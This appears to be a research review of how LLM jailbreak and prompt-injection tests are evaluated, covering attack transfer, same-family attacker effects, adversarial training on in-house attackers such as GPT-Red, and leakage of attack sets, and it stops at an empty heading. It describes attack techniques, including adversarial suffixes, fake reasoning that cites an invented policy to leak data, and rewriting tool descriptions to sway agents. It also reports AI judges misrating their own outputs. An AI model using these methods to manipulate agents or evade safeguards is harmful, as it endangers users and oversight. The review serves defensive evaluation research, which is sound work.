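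### Attacks that failed to transfer

Zou and colleagues introduced GCG in 2023, and it became well known partly because they reported that a suffix found on one model could jailbreak many others. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested this on 13 open models. They optimised each suffix to work on 25 harmful requests at once, then measured how much adding it to the same requests raised the ASR on other models.

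Suffixes from Vicuna, alone or combined with another model, Guanaco, transferred to a few models and not to others. The average increase was close to zero on the six models (from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families) that had preference training, which rewards a model for answers that people prefer. Two other attack methods also transferred inconsistently. One of them, AutoDAN, writes fluent text, so inconsistent transfer isn't limited to nonsense suffixes.

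The judge probably doesn't explain the low transfer rates that Meade and colleagues found. They used Llama Guard, which missed nearly half of the jailbreaks in Chao and colleagues' check, and they cut answers off after 64 tokens. Both choices could lower the measured rates. But when they repeated part of Zou and colleagues' original study with its more lenient judge, they still found no transfer to Llama-2-7B. Their results were similar to Zou and colleagues' on the models that both studies tested, which suggests that the studies disagree mainly because Meade and colleagues tested a wider range of targets.

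Attacks didn't reliably transfer better between related models. Suffixes from Llama-2-7B failed on Llama-2-13B, and vice versa. The Llama-2-13B suffixes had little effect to transfer, since they raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-13B itself by only 4 percentage points.

That explanation works less well in the other direction. In Tan and colleagues' table, attacks made on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna broke descendants of Llama-2-7B 40% of the time but descendants of Llama-2-13B 0.6% of the time. Llama-2-13B's descendants are hard to break, but attacks made on their own parent still succeeded 9.4% of the time. Sharing weights with the source model evidently matters much more here than belonging to the same series.

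*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* found that attacks made on open models don't consistently break proprietary ones. Its explanation is that an attack succeeds by drawing the source model's attention away from the words that reveal harmful intent, and the same text often fails to distract the target model.

Attacks hidden in images transfer even less well. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) report searching unsuccessfully for image jailbreaks that transfer between vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. According to *Simulated Ensemble Attack* (2025), attacks that work on a vision-language model often fail even against a fully fine-tuned version of the same model. In the paper's account, this creates a false sense of safety, since an attack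 designed with fine-tuning in mind may still get through.

### Why text transfers better than images

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) explains these failures by distinguishing attacks on a model's input from attacks on its internal representations. It proves that this distinction holds for two networks that compute the same function through different representations.

Suppose model A turns an input x into a hidden state h = Wx and outputs u·h. Model B rotates the hidden state by R and then rotates it back before computing the output, so it gives the same output as A for every input. If an attacker changes the input by d, both outputs change by u·Wd, so the attack transfers perfectly.

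Now suppose the attacker adds a vector e directly to the hidden state. Model A's output changes by u·e, but model B's changes by u·R⁻¹e. The most effective e for A points along u, but in B the rotation turns it away from u. For a random rotation in n dimensions, its effect on B is typically about 1/√n of its effect on A. The hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model have 4,096 dimensions, so the effect would be about 1/64 as large.

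The paper's experiments follow this pattern. Attacks on an image classifier's representations worked as well on that classifier as ordinary attacks did, but they didn't transfer to other models. The same was true of attacks on language models' representations.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* applies the argument to images. Text reaches a model as tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but an image passes through a projector, a component that converts it into the model's internal format. Each model has its own projector. An attack hidden in an image therefore behaves much like a direct change to the hidden state. The paper found that attacks on representations can transfer between vision-language models if the models' internal geometries line up closely enough after the projector.

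This account is compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding that text attacks transfer better between models with similar representations. Their measure compares the nearest neighbours of hidden states, which stay the same when all of a model's hidden states are rotated, so models A and B would have a similarity of exactly 1. A text attack can transfer when two models group inputs in the same way, but an attack on the hidden state transfers only if their coordinates also match.

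One of Tan and colleagues' results is harder to explain. As a defence, they secretly rearranged and rescaled a parent's weights before fine-tuning it. Their strongest attack's success rate on the descendants of four models fell from 67–89% to 18–31%. Yet the rearrangement left all of the parent's answers unchanged, so any text attack that works on the original parent must also work on the rearranged one. The protection can only come from the fine-tuning, which would have to change the model quite differently when it starts from the rearranged weights. That is a surprisingly large effect for a light round of training on harmless data, and someone should replicate it before developers rely on it.

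### When replayed attacks fail

A low transfer rate can mean that the attacks were weak on the source, that the source was too different from the target, or that the target is robust. Strength and similarity both predict transfer, so a tester has to rule out the first two explanations before giving the target any credit. The descendants of Llama-2-13B show how much this matters:

| Attack | Made on | ASR | Measured robustness |
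|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| GCG | the parent | 9.4% | 90.6% |
| GCG | the descendants themselves | 29.6% | 70.4% |
| Tan and colleagues' strongest attack | the parent | 62.6% | 37.4% |

A tester who replayed only the first set of attacks would conclude that these models are almost unbreakable. Developing the attacks on a closer relative raised the attack success rate about 16-fold, and using a better attack on that relative raised it a further sevenfold, nearly. The better attack, made without access to the descendants, succeeded about twice as often as GCG did with access to their weights.

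A tester who replays attacks should therefore report how often they worked on the source model, and include the target's closest available relative as a source. For a fine-tuned model, this is the parent. For a closed model with no public relatives, it could be an open model distilled from its harmless answers. Without such a source, a failed transfer test is weak evidence that the target is robust. Some of the dissimilar pairs in Angell and colleagues' study also showed strong transfer, so a model with no close relatives can still be vulnerable.

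## Does an attacker model do better against its own family?

Replaying old attacks tests whether two models share a weakness. An attacker model that writes new attacks can adjust to the target's replies whether or not the two models are related, but it might still do better or worse against its own family. Any such difference would affect some developers' scores more than others. OpenAI tests its GPT models with GPT-Red, which is itself a GPT model. Outside researchers need attackers that don't refuse, and often use Qwen. *ATTCK-R* (2026) tried several attacker models and found that only the Qwen3 models reliably wrote attacks for its full set of harmful requests. Qwen targets therefore face attackers from their own family in many tests, while Claude targets mostly face attackers from other families.

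### Why kinship might help or hurt

An attacker from the target's own family may have an advantage in imitating the target's style of reasoning. GPT-Red imitated that style when it planted fake reasoning. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, the fake reasoning cited an invented policy to justify a command that leaks data. A GPT model may be able to write in that style more easily than a Claude or Qwen model. But GPT-Red sometimes saw everything the target did during practice, and a model from another family might learn to copy the style if it had the same access. These tests compared GPT-Red with people and with GPT-5.5, another GPT model, so its success doesn't show how much shared lineage contributed.

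An attacker from the target's own family may also write requests that the target is more likely to accept, if both models learned from the same data what a legitimate request looks like. This could happen even if the attacker isn't told that the target is related to it. Kritz and colleagues told their attackers only that they would be talking to another AI model, and Hagendorff and colleagues called the target a "large language model". Any family advantage in those studies must come from the attacker's usual behavior, because nobody instructed it to use information about itself.

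On the other hand, models from the same family may share blind spots. If a developer's training data never covered a certain trick, the attacker is unlikely to try it and the target is unlikely to have learned to resist it. An attacker from another family might find it immediately.

Safety training can also make the attacker refuse. In *ATTCK-R*, Llama-3.3-70B produced usable attacks for only 16 of 100 requests when the target was a small Llama model, 17 when it was a Qwen model, and 21 when it was Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Its refusals hardly depended on whether the target was from its own family, and they make it a weak attacker whatever the target.

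### Separating kinship from strength

An attacker may do well against its own family because it is strong, or because the family's targets are weak. A simple model separates these explanations from kinship:

logit(ASR) = attacker effect + target effect + c × same-family

Here same-family is 1 if the attacker and target are related and 0 otherwise. Being related multiplies the odds of success by e^c, where c is the kinship effect, so a positive c means that attackers do better against related targets than their general strength would predict.

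In the invented example below, family A has one attacker and two targets, while family B has one of each.

| Invented figures | Target A1 | Target A2 | Target B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker A | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Attacker B | 10% | 25% | 10% |

The three same-family pairs have an average ASR of 45%, compared with 28% for the three cross-family pairs. The same-family average is higher only because attacker A is stronger and two of the targets belong to its family. A's odds of success are nine times attacker B's against every target, including B1, which belongs to B's family.

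If kinship helped, A's lead over B would be larger on A's relatives and smaller on B's. On A1 and A2, the logarithm of A's odds advantage equals the difference in strength plus c, and on B1 it equals the difference in strength minus c. So c is half the gap between the two logarithms:

c = ½ × [ln(A's odds advantage on A's relatives) − ln(A's odds advantage on B's relatives)]

In this example, c = ½ × (ln 9 − ln 9) = 0. The calculation needs at least two attackers from different families, and each must attack models from both families.

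### What the published results show

There is little direct evidence, since the published comparisons come from studies of other questions and none estimates c. Kritz and colleagues provide the clearest numbers, because two of their attackers each attacked a copy of itself, the other attacker's model and two unrelated models. The table shows their ASRs on 200 requests, with the ratio of the two attackers' odds added.

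| Attacker | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 91.0% | 24.0% | 93.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.5% | 14.5% | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemini's odds advantage | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The two self-attacks succeeded 91% and 14.5% of the time, a gap that mostly reflects how different the targets are. Gemini's advantage as an attacker was slightly larger against itself (2.3) than against Claude (1.9), which gives c = ½ × (ln 2.3 − ln 1.9), or about 0.1, enough to raise an ASR of 50% to about 53%. With 200 requests per pair, the 95% confidence interval for c is roughly −0.3 to 0.5, so kinship could lower the 50% to 43% or raise it to 62%. The advantage varied more between the two unrelated targets (1.3 and 1.9) than between the two related ones, which also suggests that the small positive value is noise.

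The same study allows a rough test of whether Gemini tends to miss its own weaknesses. If it does, Claude should succeed on an unusually large share of the requests where Gemini failed against itself. Attacking the same model in each case, Claude succeeded on 11 of the 18 requests where Gemini failed against itself, 11 of the 14 where Gemini failed against GPT-4o, and all seven where Gemini failed against Llama. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that Gemini was especially likely to miss its own weaknesses.

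Other self-attacks have been unimpressive. When Chao and colleagues used PAIR against Vicuna, a copy of Vicuna was a worse attacker than Mixtral. In Kritz and colleagues' preliminary run, GPT-4o did poorly against a copy of itself. Any advantage Vicuna and GPT-4o had from attacking their own copies didn't make up for their weaknesses as attackers.

Each of the four attackers in Hagendorff and colleagues' study had a relative or a copy among the nine targets. DeepSeek-R1 was the most successful attacker and DeepSeek-V3 the easiest target, so that pair would have a high success rate even if c were zero. Qwen3 235B did badly against all nine targets, even though one of them, Qwen3 30B, was among the easiest for the attackers as a group.

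Panfilov and colleagues have by far the most data. Their 22 attackers and the original versions of the same models form 484 pairs, 120 of them within a single series. Raw averages would again mislead, because the Llama 2 models are weak attackers and unusually robust targets, while the strongest attacker is a Qwen model. Adding a family term to their fits, which did not include one, would be an easy way to estimate c, though someone would first have to decide whether Vicuna, built on Llama 2's weights, counts as a Llama. The estimate would also leave out any effect of refusals, because Panfilov and colleagues removed refusal behavior from their attackers.

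A large capability gap between attacker and target can look like kinship in this model. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* reports that Opus 4.7 succeeded 65% of the time against itself and 95% against Qwen2.5-7B, while Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 78% of the time against itself. Given these rates and c = 0, Qwen2.5-7B should succeed against Opus about 26% of the time, but attackers that far behind their target had success rates close to zero. A rate of 1% would give a c of about 1.8, a very large kinship effect. More likely, a small model can't sustain an argument with a much stronger one. Comparing attackers of similar capability, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reduces this problem.

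### Can a model persuade its own copy?

In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion without asking for anything obviously harmful, so refusals probably mattered less. An AI agent often has to choose between similar tools, such as competing weather services, by reading their names and descriptions. In the attack, a model rewrites one tool's name and description, gets feedback on how often the agent chose it, and tries again. After ten rounds, it keeps the most successful version. The agent had five suitable tools, so random choice would pick each about 20% of the time.

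Sneh and colleagues first had six models attack copies of themselves. The promoted tool's share of selections rose to 82% for DeepSeek Chat, 74% for GPT-OSS-20B and between 34% and 51% for the other four. They then showed some of the models the best descriptions that other models had written, and found that the agent's susceptibility mattered more than which model attacked it. DeepSeek chose the promoted tool about 60% of the time, whichever model had written the description, while Gemini and Llama typically chose it 20% to 40% of the time.

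Sneh and colleagues also report a "self-bias", in which the most effective description for DeepSeek, Gemini or GPT-OSS was often the one that model had written. They suggest a link with earlier work by Panickssery and colleagues, who found that language models prefer their own writing to human writing.

A simpler explanation is practice. Each model had spent ten rounds adjusting its description to its own copy, while the other agents saw only the finished text, so only the self-attacks were adaptive. For DeepSeek, the rounds after the second added up to 20 percentage points, about the difference between its 82% self-attack and the 60% average. Practice alone could therefore account for the whole self-bias. A fair test would give every attacker ten rounds against every agent.

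The study also gives a reason to doubt that models know what persuades their own copies. Sneh and colleagues added the same short sales pitch to every description, including a claim that over 100,000 users trusted the tool. This fixed text beat the self-attack on five of the six models. Grok 3 Mini chose the tool 90% of the time with the sales pitch, but only 51% with the description that its own copy had spent ten rounds improving.

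### Practising on the target's relatives

An attacker can also adapt to a family it doesn't belong to. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) trained attackers against one model and tested them on others. An attacker trained against Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 64% of requests against the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 45% against Llama-3.1-8B and 43% against GPT-OSS-20B. The paper concludes that models in the same family share some safety patterns.

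That may be true, but Qwen2.5-72B may also be an easier target than the other two. In the same paper, an attacker trained against Gemma-3-27B succeeded 77% of the time against that model and 81% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, which it hadn't trained against, probably because the smaller model was easier to break.

The formula for c can separate the two explanations if "same-family" is redefined to mean that the test target is related to the practice target. A researcher could run one attacker trained against Qwen2.5-7B and another trained against GPT-OSS-20B on both Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. The second attacker already has a 75% success rate against GPT-OSS-120B, but the comparison also requires the other three success rates.

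### When the judge is a relative

The judge may also be related to the attacker or the target. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they make the same mistakes than their accuracy would predict. It found that judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for differences in accuracy. The effect of such favouritism on an attack test is harder to predict. A judge might rate a related model's answer as more useful, and so more harmful, or as more sensible, and so less harmful.

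If one judge scores every pair, a bias about certain targets mostly ends up in the target effects, and a bias about certain attackers in the attacker effects. Either bias would distort a ranking of models but have little effect on c. Self-judging is a bigger problem for c, because if each attacker judges its own attempts, the judge is related to the target exactly when the attacker is, and any favouritism towards its own family looks like a kinship effect.

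Kritz and colleagues initially let attackers judge themselves, but the attackers often rated their attacks as successful when the answer contained nothing harmful. The researchers then made GPT-4o, which was also one of the targets, the judge and added a second judge that the attackers never saw. Panfilov and colleagues used each attacker as the judge inside its own attack, but had a separate model decide the final score. In Hagendorff and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was an attacker, a target and one of three judges. Grok 3 was a target and a judge, and had also written the harmful requests. Averaging the three judges' scores reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism but doesn't remove it.

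*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested eight models with prompt injections, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as both attacker and judge. Haiku's attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time against another copy of itself, 32% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Because there was only one attacker, these figures can't show whether attacking a model from its own family helped. Haiku had also been used to filter the scenarios beforehand, which may have raised the success rate against Haiku in particular.

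To check for favouritism, Dingeto and Leeney had GPT-5.4 re-judge 178 attempts in which Haiku had been the attacker, target and judge. The two judges disagreed on 14 attempts. GPT-5.4 found harm in 11 that Haiku had marked as failed attacks, and no harm in three that Haiku had marked as harmful. Dingeto and Leeney note that self-preference would produce the opposite pattern, which is true if Haiku would favour itself as the attacker. But Haiku was also the target, and a judge that favoured itself as the target would overlook harm, as Haiku apparently did here. Having GPT-5.4 re-judge Haiku's attacks on an unrelated target, such as Gemini, would show whether Haiku overlooks as much harm when the answers aren't its own.

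## What does a score mean when the model was trained on the same attacker's attacks?

Training a target on an attacker's attacks links the two models more closely than belonging to the same model family does. It usually lowers that attacker's attack success rate (ASR) against the target. But the ASR can be the same whether the target has learned to resist attacks in general or only to recognise that attacker's usual patterns.

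Suppose every trick works half the time, and an attacker uses one trick in 90% of its attacks. If the target learns to resist only that trick, the ASR drops from 50% to 5%, because only the other 10% of attacks can still succeed. A rival attacker that uses the same trick in only 10% of its attacks would still succeed 45% of the time. If the target had instead become ten times harder to break with every trick, the ASR would be 5% for both attackers.

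How much a low ASR shows therefore depends on what the test shares with the training. From closest to most distant, a tester can use:

- the same prompts, which the target may simply have memorised
- new prompts from the same attacker, in scenarios like those used in training
- the same attacker in new scenarios, with other tasks, tools or goals
- a different attacker

Only a different attacker can show that the resistance extends beyond the attacker used in training.

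### How OpenAI tested GPT-5.6

GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, generated attacks for GPT-5.6's training and for much of its testing. The table sorts the main tests that Wallace and colleagues report by how closely they resemble that training.

| Test | Distance from training | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks | same attacker, new prompts | just over 50% to 89% robust (range includes the next row) |
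| Held-out datasets and all coding tasks | same attacker, new scenarios | see above |
| New GPT-Red attacks in a copy of the 2025 competition | same attacker, new scenarios | ASR below 4% |
| Fake-reasoning attacks | closely related attacker, new prompts | 95.9% robust (GPT-5.1: 5.2%) |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | different attackers, replayed | 100% robust |

The researchers measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks succeeded against a defender model, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This test is harder than one using a random split, and a good result shows that the model did more than memorise prompts. But a weak attack and a strong one can rely on the same trick, such as fake reasoning that is written badly in the weak attack and well in the strong one.

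The held-out scenarios are more informative. OpenAI kept one dataset from each domain, such as web search, and all of agentic coding out of the training. GPT-5.6 failed almost half the time on the hardest of these tests. Some of those failures may be grading errors, since Wallace and colleagues warn that noise in the tests can keep any model from reaching 100%.

In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red could test drafts on GPT-5.6 before submitting an attack, so this test was adaptive. The scenarios and goals also differed from those in GPT-Red's training. The new figure is far lower than the 84% of scenarios that GPT-Red broke on GPT-5.1, but the two aren't directly comparable because the new one is an average over attempts. If every attempt had a 4% chance of success, for example, ten independent attempts would break about a third of the scenarios. OpenAI ran the test without the additional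 safeguards in its deployed products, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

The order of training also favoured GPT-5.6. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red could adjust its drafts to the new model, but its weights were never updated against that model. In Yin and colleagues' study, training an attacker against its new target more than doubled the attacker's success rate, so another round of training might restore much of GPT-Red's lost success.

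The fake-reasoning result is the most dramatic in the table, but it shows the least about other attackers. The test attacks came from an OpenAI attacker that specialised in this trick, which GPT-Red also uses. The comparison with GPT-5.1 spans several models, and OpenAI had been training on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2. The improvement is real, and it is useful because this attack worked on many models. It shows that OpenAI fixed a known weakness, but it is little evidence about weaknesses that OpenAI's attackers haven't found.

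In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports an even lower failure rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship version, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which arrive in a chat message instead of a document or web page. Failure rates against GPT-Red's attacks therefore range from one in 2,000 to almost one in two, depending mostly on the kind of attack and whether the testers selected the strong ones.

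### What the human attacks add

The human attacks are the clearest evidence about unrelated attackers. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one apparent success was a grading error. It also did better than GPT-5.1 on TensorTrust, a set of attacks that people wrote in an online game about stealing passwords.

But these attacks were replays, written for earlier models by competitors who never had a chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. Near-perfect scores on such replays have also become common. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, fewer than 1% of the attacks replayed from the same competition work on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

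The same study shows that such a score guarantees little. Sixteen copies of Gemini 4 Argon, sharing notes and their best attempts, attacked another copy of Argon in each of 100 scenarios. They broke it in 34 of them, using at most 320 queries on each. They succeeded partly because the goals were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood-pressure reading while booking a tutor. Knowing how to spot dangerous actions doesn't help a model here, because it has to recognise that the instruction came from a source it shouldn't obey. The study didn't include GPT-5.6.

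The choice of goals also matters for adversarial training. GPT-Red's goals in training included stealing data, running untrusted code and deleting files, so a model trained on its attacks could learn to distrust those actions in particular. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) points out that finding better attacks for one goal doesn't establish resistance to others. Its examples stay close to the user's task, such as changing one important fact in a mostly correct answer.

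### Attackers from outside OpenAI

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that these results come from OpenAI's own evaluation framework and still need independent testing. Yin and colleagues, at Penn State and Purdue, come closest to testing them independently. Within ten attempts, their small Qwen attacker broke GPT-5.6-Luna in 93.8% of cases and GPT-5.6-Terra in 45.0%. Its success rate per attempt was 69.6% against Luna and 18.3% against Terra.

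This attacker was trained on the AgentDyn benchmark, then tested on AgentDojo without further training. The version trained up to Luna broke Luna in 72.5% of cases, and the version trained up to Terra broke Terra in 29.9%. A fixed template and the untrained Qwen model scored zero against both targets, so a tester using only those two attackers would have reported perfect robustness.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's. Yin and colleagues didn't test Sol, and Luna and Terra may have had less adversarial training. The team also trained its attacker against both models and ran them at medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI used roughly high effort. Still, if Luna and Terra had adversarial training similar to Sol's, much of its benefit disappeared against an unrelated attacker that had trained against them.

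The attacker also broke GPT-6-Luna, a successor model it had never trained against, in 47.3% of cases within ten attempts. The rate was 80% on GitHub tasks and 15% on shopping tasks. The template and the untrained attacker again scored zero.

Yin and colleagues' results for Meta's Muse-Spark models are an example of evidence of general improvement. Meta had reported that version 1.3 resisted prompt injection better than version 1.2, and Meta presumably hadn't trained on these researchers' attacks.

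| Attacker's last training target | Muse-Spark-1.2, ASR@10 | Muse-Spark-1.3, ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35.5% | 22.0% |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 82.3% | 73.9% |

Both attackers did worse against the newer model, so the modest improvement probably isn't specific to either of them. GPT-5.6's large improvements are against OpenAI's own attackers, and no comparable before-and-after test used an outside attacker that adapts.

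### Do defenders trained in self-play resist other people's attacks?

Small open models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can apply different training methods to the same starting model. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen2.5-7B, including their own, AdvGRPO. Self-RedTeam uses one model as both attacker and defender, while AdvGame and AdvGRPO train two separate models against each other. The researchers tested the defenders on four sets of prompts from other sources. One set, DAN, consists of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which tell the model to play a character without rules.

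| Defender's training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% |

The middle columns are ASRs, so lower is better. The figures for Self-RedTeam and AdvGame come from the AdvGame paper.

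Training against one's own attacker can help against other people's attacks, but the benefit varies widely. Self-RedTeam halved the ASR on WildJailbreak and barely changed it on the other three sets. AdvGRPO cut the ASR by at least three-quarters on three sets, but by only 39% on DAN. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that their attacker had settled on too few kinds of attack to prepare the defender for DAN.

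AdvGame did best on DAN, but its defender also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous, so some of its robustness may come from refusing more requests of all kinds. All four sets are fixed lists, so the table shows how the defenders handle unfamiliar attacks, but not how they would handle an unfamiliar attacker that adapts to them.

### Keeping whole kinds of attack out of training

Khan and Akhil P (2026), in *Antares-Smaug*, separated training from testing more strictly. Their target, Laya, is a small model that labels a text by picking one of several options, such as positive or negative for a review. It writes no text, so an attack succeeds by changing its choice. They sorted their attacks into families and fine-tuned Laya on four of them: direct commands, planted labels, character noise and irrelevant boilerplate. They trained a control model on the same number of extra examples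 without attacks.

| Attacks in the test | Control model | Trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and planted labels, as in training | 20.0% | 0.4% |
| New families of planted sentences | 33.4% | 3.4% |
| New Unicode tricks and new boilerplate | 25.4% | 20.2% |

The training cut successful new sentence attacks by 90%, so the model had learned more than the wording of its training examples. But it cut the successes in the last row by only a fifth, even though it had included character noise and boilerplate. Resistance carried over well between attacks that looked alike. Training on commands alone protected the model from planted labels almost as well as from commands.

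A typical held-out string succeeded against the trained model only 5% of the time, but when Khan and Akhil P picked the best of 34 strings for each text, they succeeded on 58% of texts. For a similar model without this training, the figures were 23% and 87%. Training therefore cut the average success rate by more than three-quarters but the best-of-34 rate by only a third.

Laya is very different from a chatbot, and Khan and Akhil P trained each version only once. They also wrote both the training attacks and the held-out ones. They expect another author's attacks to give different numbers, which is a reason to prefer a test by someone who had no part in the training.

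### How a narrow attacker trains a narrow defender

As described earlier, attackers trained with reinforcement learning tend to repeat themselves, and their defenders then train on these repetitive attacks. In three early runs reported in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, attacks that presented the harmful request as a hypothetical question rose from about 7% of the total to between 41% and 74%. In a later run, they rose from 16% to 56% of the defender's attack examples within six rounds.

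The study measured diversity as the average distance between attacks on the same request. After 12 updates, an attacker facing a fixed defender kept about 50% of the diversity it had before training, while one facing a learning defender kept 89%. After 24 updates, the figures were 52% and 55%. A learning defender therefore seems to delay the loss of diversity without preventing it.

The attacker probably stayed close to its earlier successes because its reward counted only whether an attack worked. Attacks similar to those successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than others, whether or not the defender was learning, so staying close to them consistently earned more reward. The evidence comes from one run per condition, and the paper doesn't claim to have established the cause.

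By the last rounds, the defender had moved towards the safe answer on every training example checked, but 57% to 65% of the attacker's new attempts still succeeded. This failure did not show up in the defender's training scores, even though the new prompts came from the same attacker. The defender's training was brief, and longer training might have done better.

GPT-Red may be less narrow. OpenAI trained it against many defenders to avoid this problem, and Wallace and colleagues found its attacks diverse when they read them. But reading attacks is a weaker check than measuring their diversity, because a reader may not notice that a kind of attack is missing.

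### When published attacks enter the training data

A test with someone else's attacks is fair only if the target model hasn't trained on them. A model can train on them by accident, because researchers publish many attack collections and developers train on large amounts of public text. TensorTrust, for example, has been public since 2023. If a model has trained on a collection, its result on that collection belongs with the weakest kind of test, which reuses prompts from training, even though someone else wrote the attacks.

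Wallace and colleagues list the 2025 competition's attacks as held out, and their results show no sign that any leaked into training. But a model could score 100% with or without a leak. A tester could check by comparing the target's scores on published and unpublished attacks from the same competition. If the target did much better on the published attacks, leakage would be a likely reason.

Automated attackers can also be trained on published attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests with Shade, an attacker that the testing company Gray Swan had trained partly on techniques from its public competitions. If a target's developer had trained the target on attacks from the same competitions, Shade would use many of the tricks the target had learned to resist, despite being nominally a different attacker. A low ASR against Shade would then be weaker evidence of how well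 the target resists attackers with other backgrounds. Gray Swan had also trained Shade against Claude models, so the report advises caution when comparing models.

Keeping attacks private avoids leakage but makes independent checks harder. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* notes that most researchers who build adaptive attackers don't release them, for fear of misuse. The only open, reproducible attacker its team found broke a protected version of Gemini 3.6 Flash in 2 of 80 scenarios, while the team's own attacker broke it in 6 of 80 within 25 queries. An outsider limited to public tools would therefore struggle to check a developer's claim about a new model.

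### Why developers still train on their own attacker

OpenAI mainly argues that the usual tests no longer find weaknesses. Its *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to the model's safety documentation, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1.000 on a test of known prompt injections, but GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 0.998. Such a test can't show which model is safer or what to fix, yet GPT-Red could break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5.

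People can find failures, but OpenAI argues that they can't write enough varied attacks to train a model on. In one of OpenAI's experiments, defenders trained against a learning attacker improved faster and ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed one. Most of the attacks in that comparison came from OpenAI's own attackers, so the result is weaker evidence about robustness to outside attackers.

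An early version of GPT-Red discovered the fake-reasoning attack, which worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. Another research group independently found the same attack at about the same time. Outsiders will therefore find at least some of the weaknesses that an in-house attacker finds, so training the model to resist them protects it from more than GPT-Red.

Besides GPT-Red, OpenAI used human experts and external testers to attack GPT-5.6. It also spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests.

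This is a strong case for using GPT-Red to find and fix weaknesses, but a much weaker case for using it to measure the weaknesses that remain. A developer could do both by training two attackers and using only one to train the target. If the ASR then fell much further for that attacker than for the held-out one, the difference would estimate how much of the improvement was specific to the attacker used in training. The two attackers would need different starting models and practice targets, or they might learn the same techniques and make a narrow defence look general.

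## Does the ranking of models hold when the attacker changes?

A second, held-out attacker can show whether a developer's model has really improved. Someone choosing between several models needs to know whether the one that did best in one test would still do best against a different attacker. A stronger attacker may break every model more often without changing their order, in which case the weaker attacker's scores overstated robustness but ranked the models correctly. If the order also changes, the ranking only holds for attackers like the one in the test.

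Some rankings hold when the attacker changes. Kritz and colleagues' four targets ranked in the same order under both of the study's strong attackers, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rankings reversed in other studies, but some of those reversals could be noise.

### How two targets can trade places

The capability-gap formula gives each target its own line, logit(ASR) = k × gap + b. If every target had the same k, the lines would be parallel and the targets' order would never change, but lines with different slopes must cross somewhere. The table shows two invented targets with the same capability score, so any attacker has the same gap to both.

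| Capability gap | Target X (k = 1.0, b = −1.0) | Target Y (k = 2.5, b = −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 2% |
| 0 | 27% | 18% |
| +1 | 50% | 73% |
| +2 | 73% | 97% |

Y looks far safer than X against a weak attacker but far less safe against a strong one. The lines cross where the gap equals (b of X − b of Y) / (k of Y − k of X) = 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33, and both ASRs are 34% at that point. A real target might behave like Y if its safety training stops nearly all crude attacks but few skilled ones.

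Even when the true ranking is the same for every attacker, a test can get it wrong. Suppose the odds of breaking one model are always three times the odds of breaking another. A weak attacker might succeed on 3% of requests against the first and 1% against the second, a middling one on 75% and 50%, and a very strong one on 99.3% and 98%. With 200 requests per model, the weak attacker would succeed about six times against the first and twice against the second, and chance could easily reverse that order. So a ranking is most reliable when the attacker succeeds about half the time, and a test that nearly every model passes or fails gives little information about their order.

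### Eight attackers and two targets

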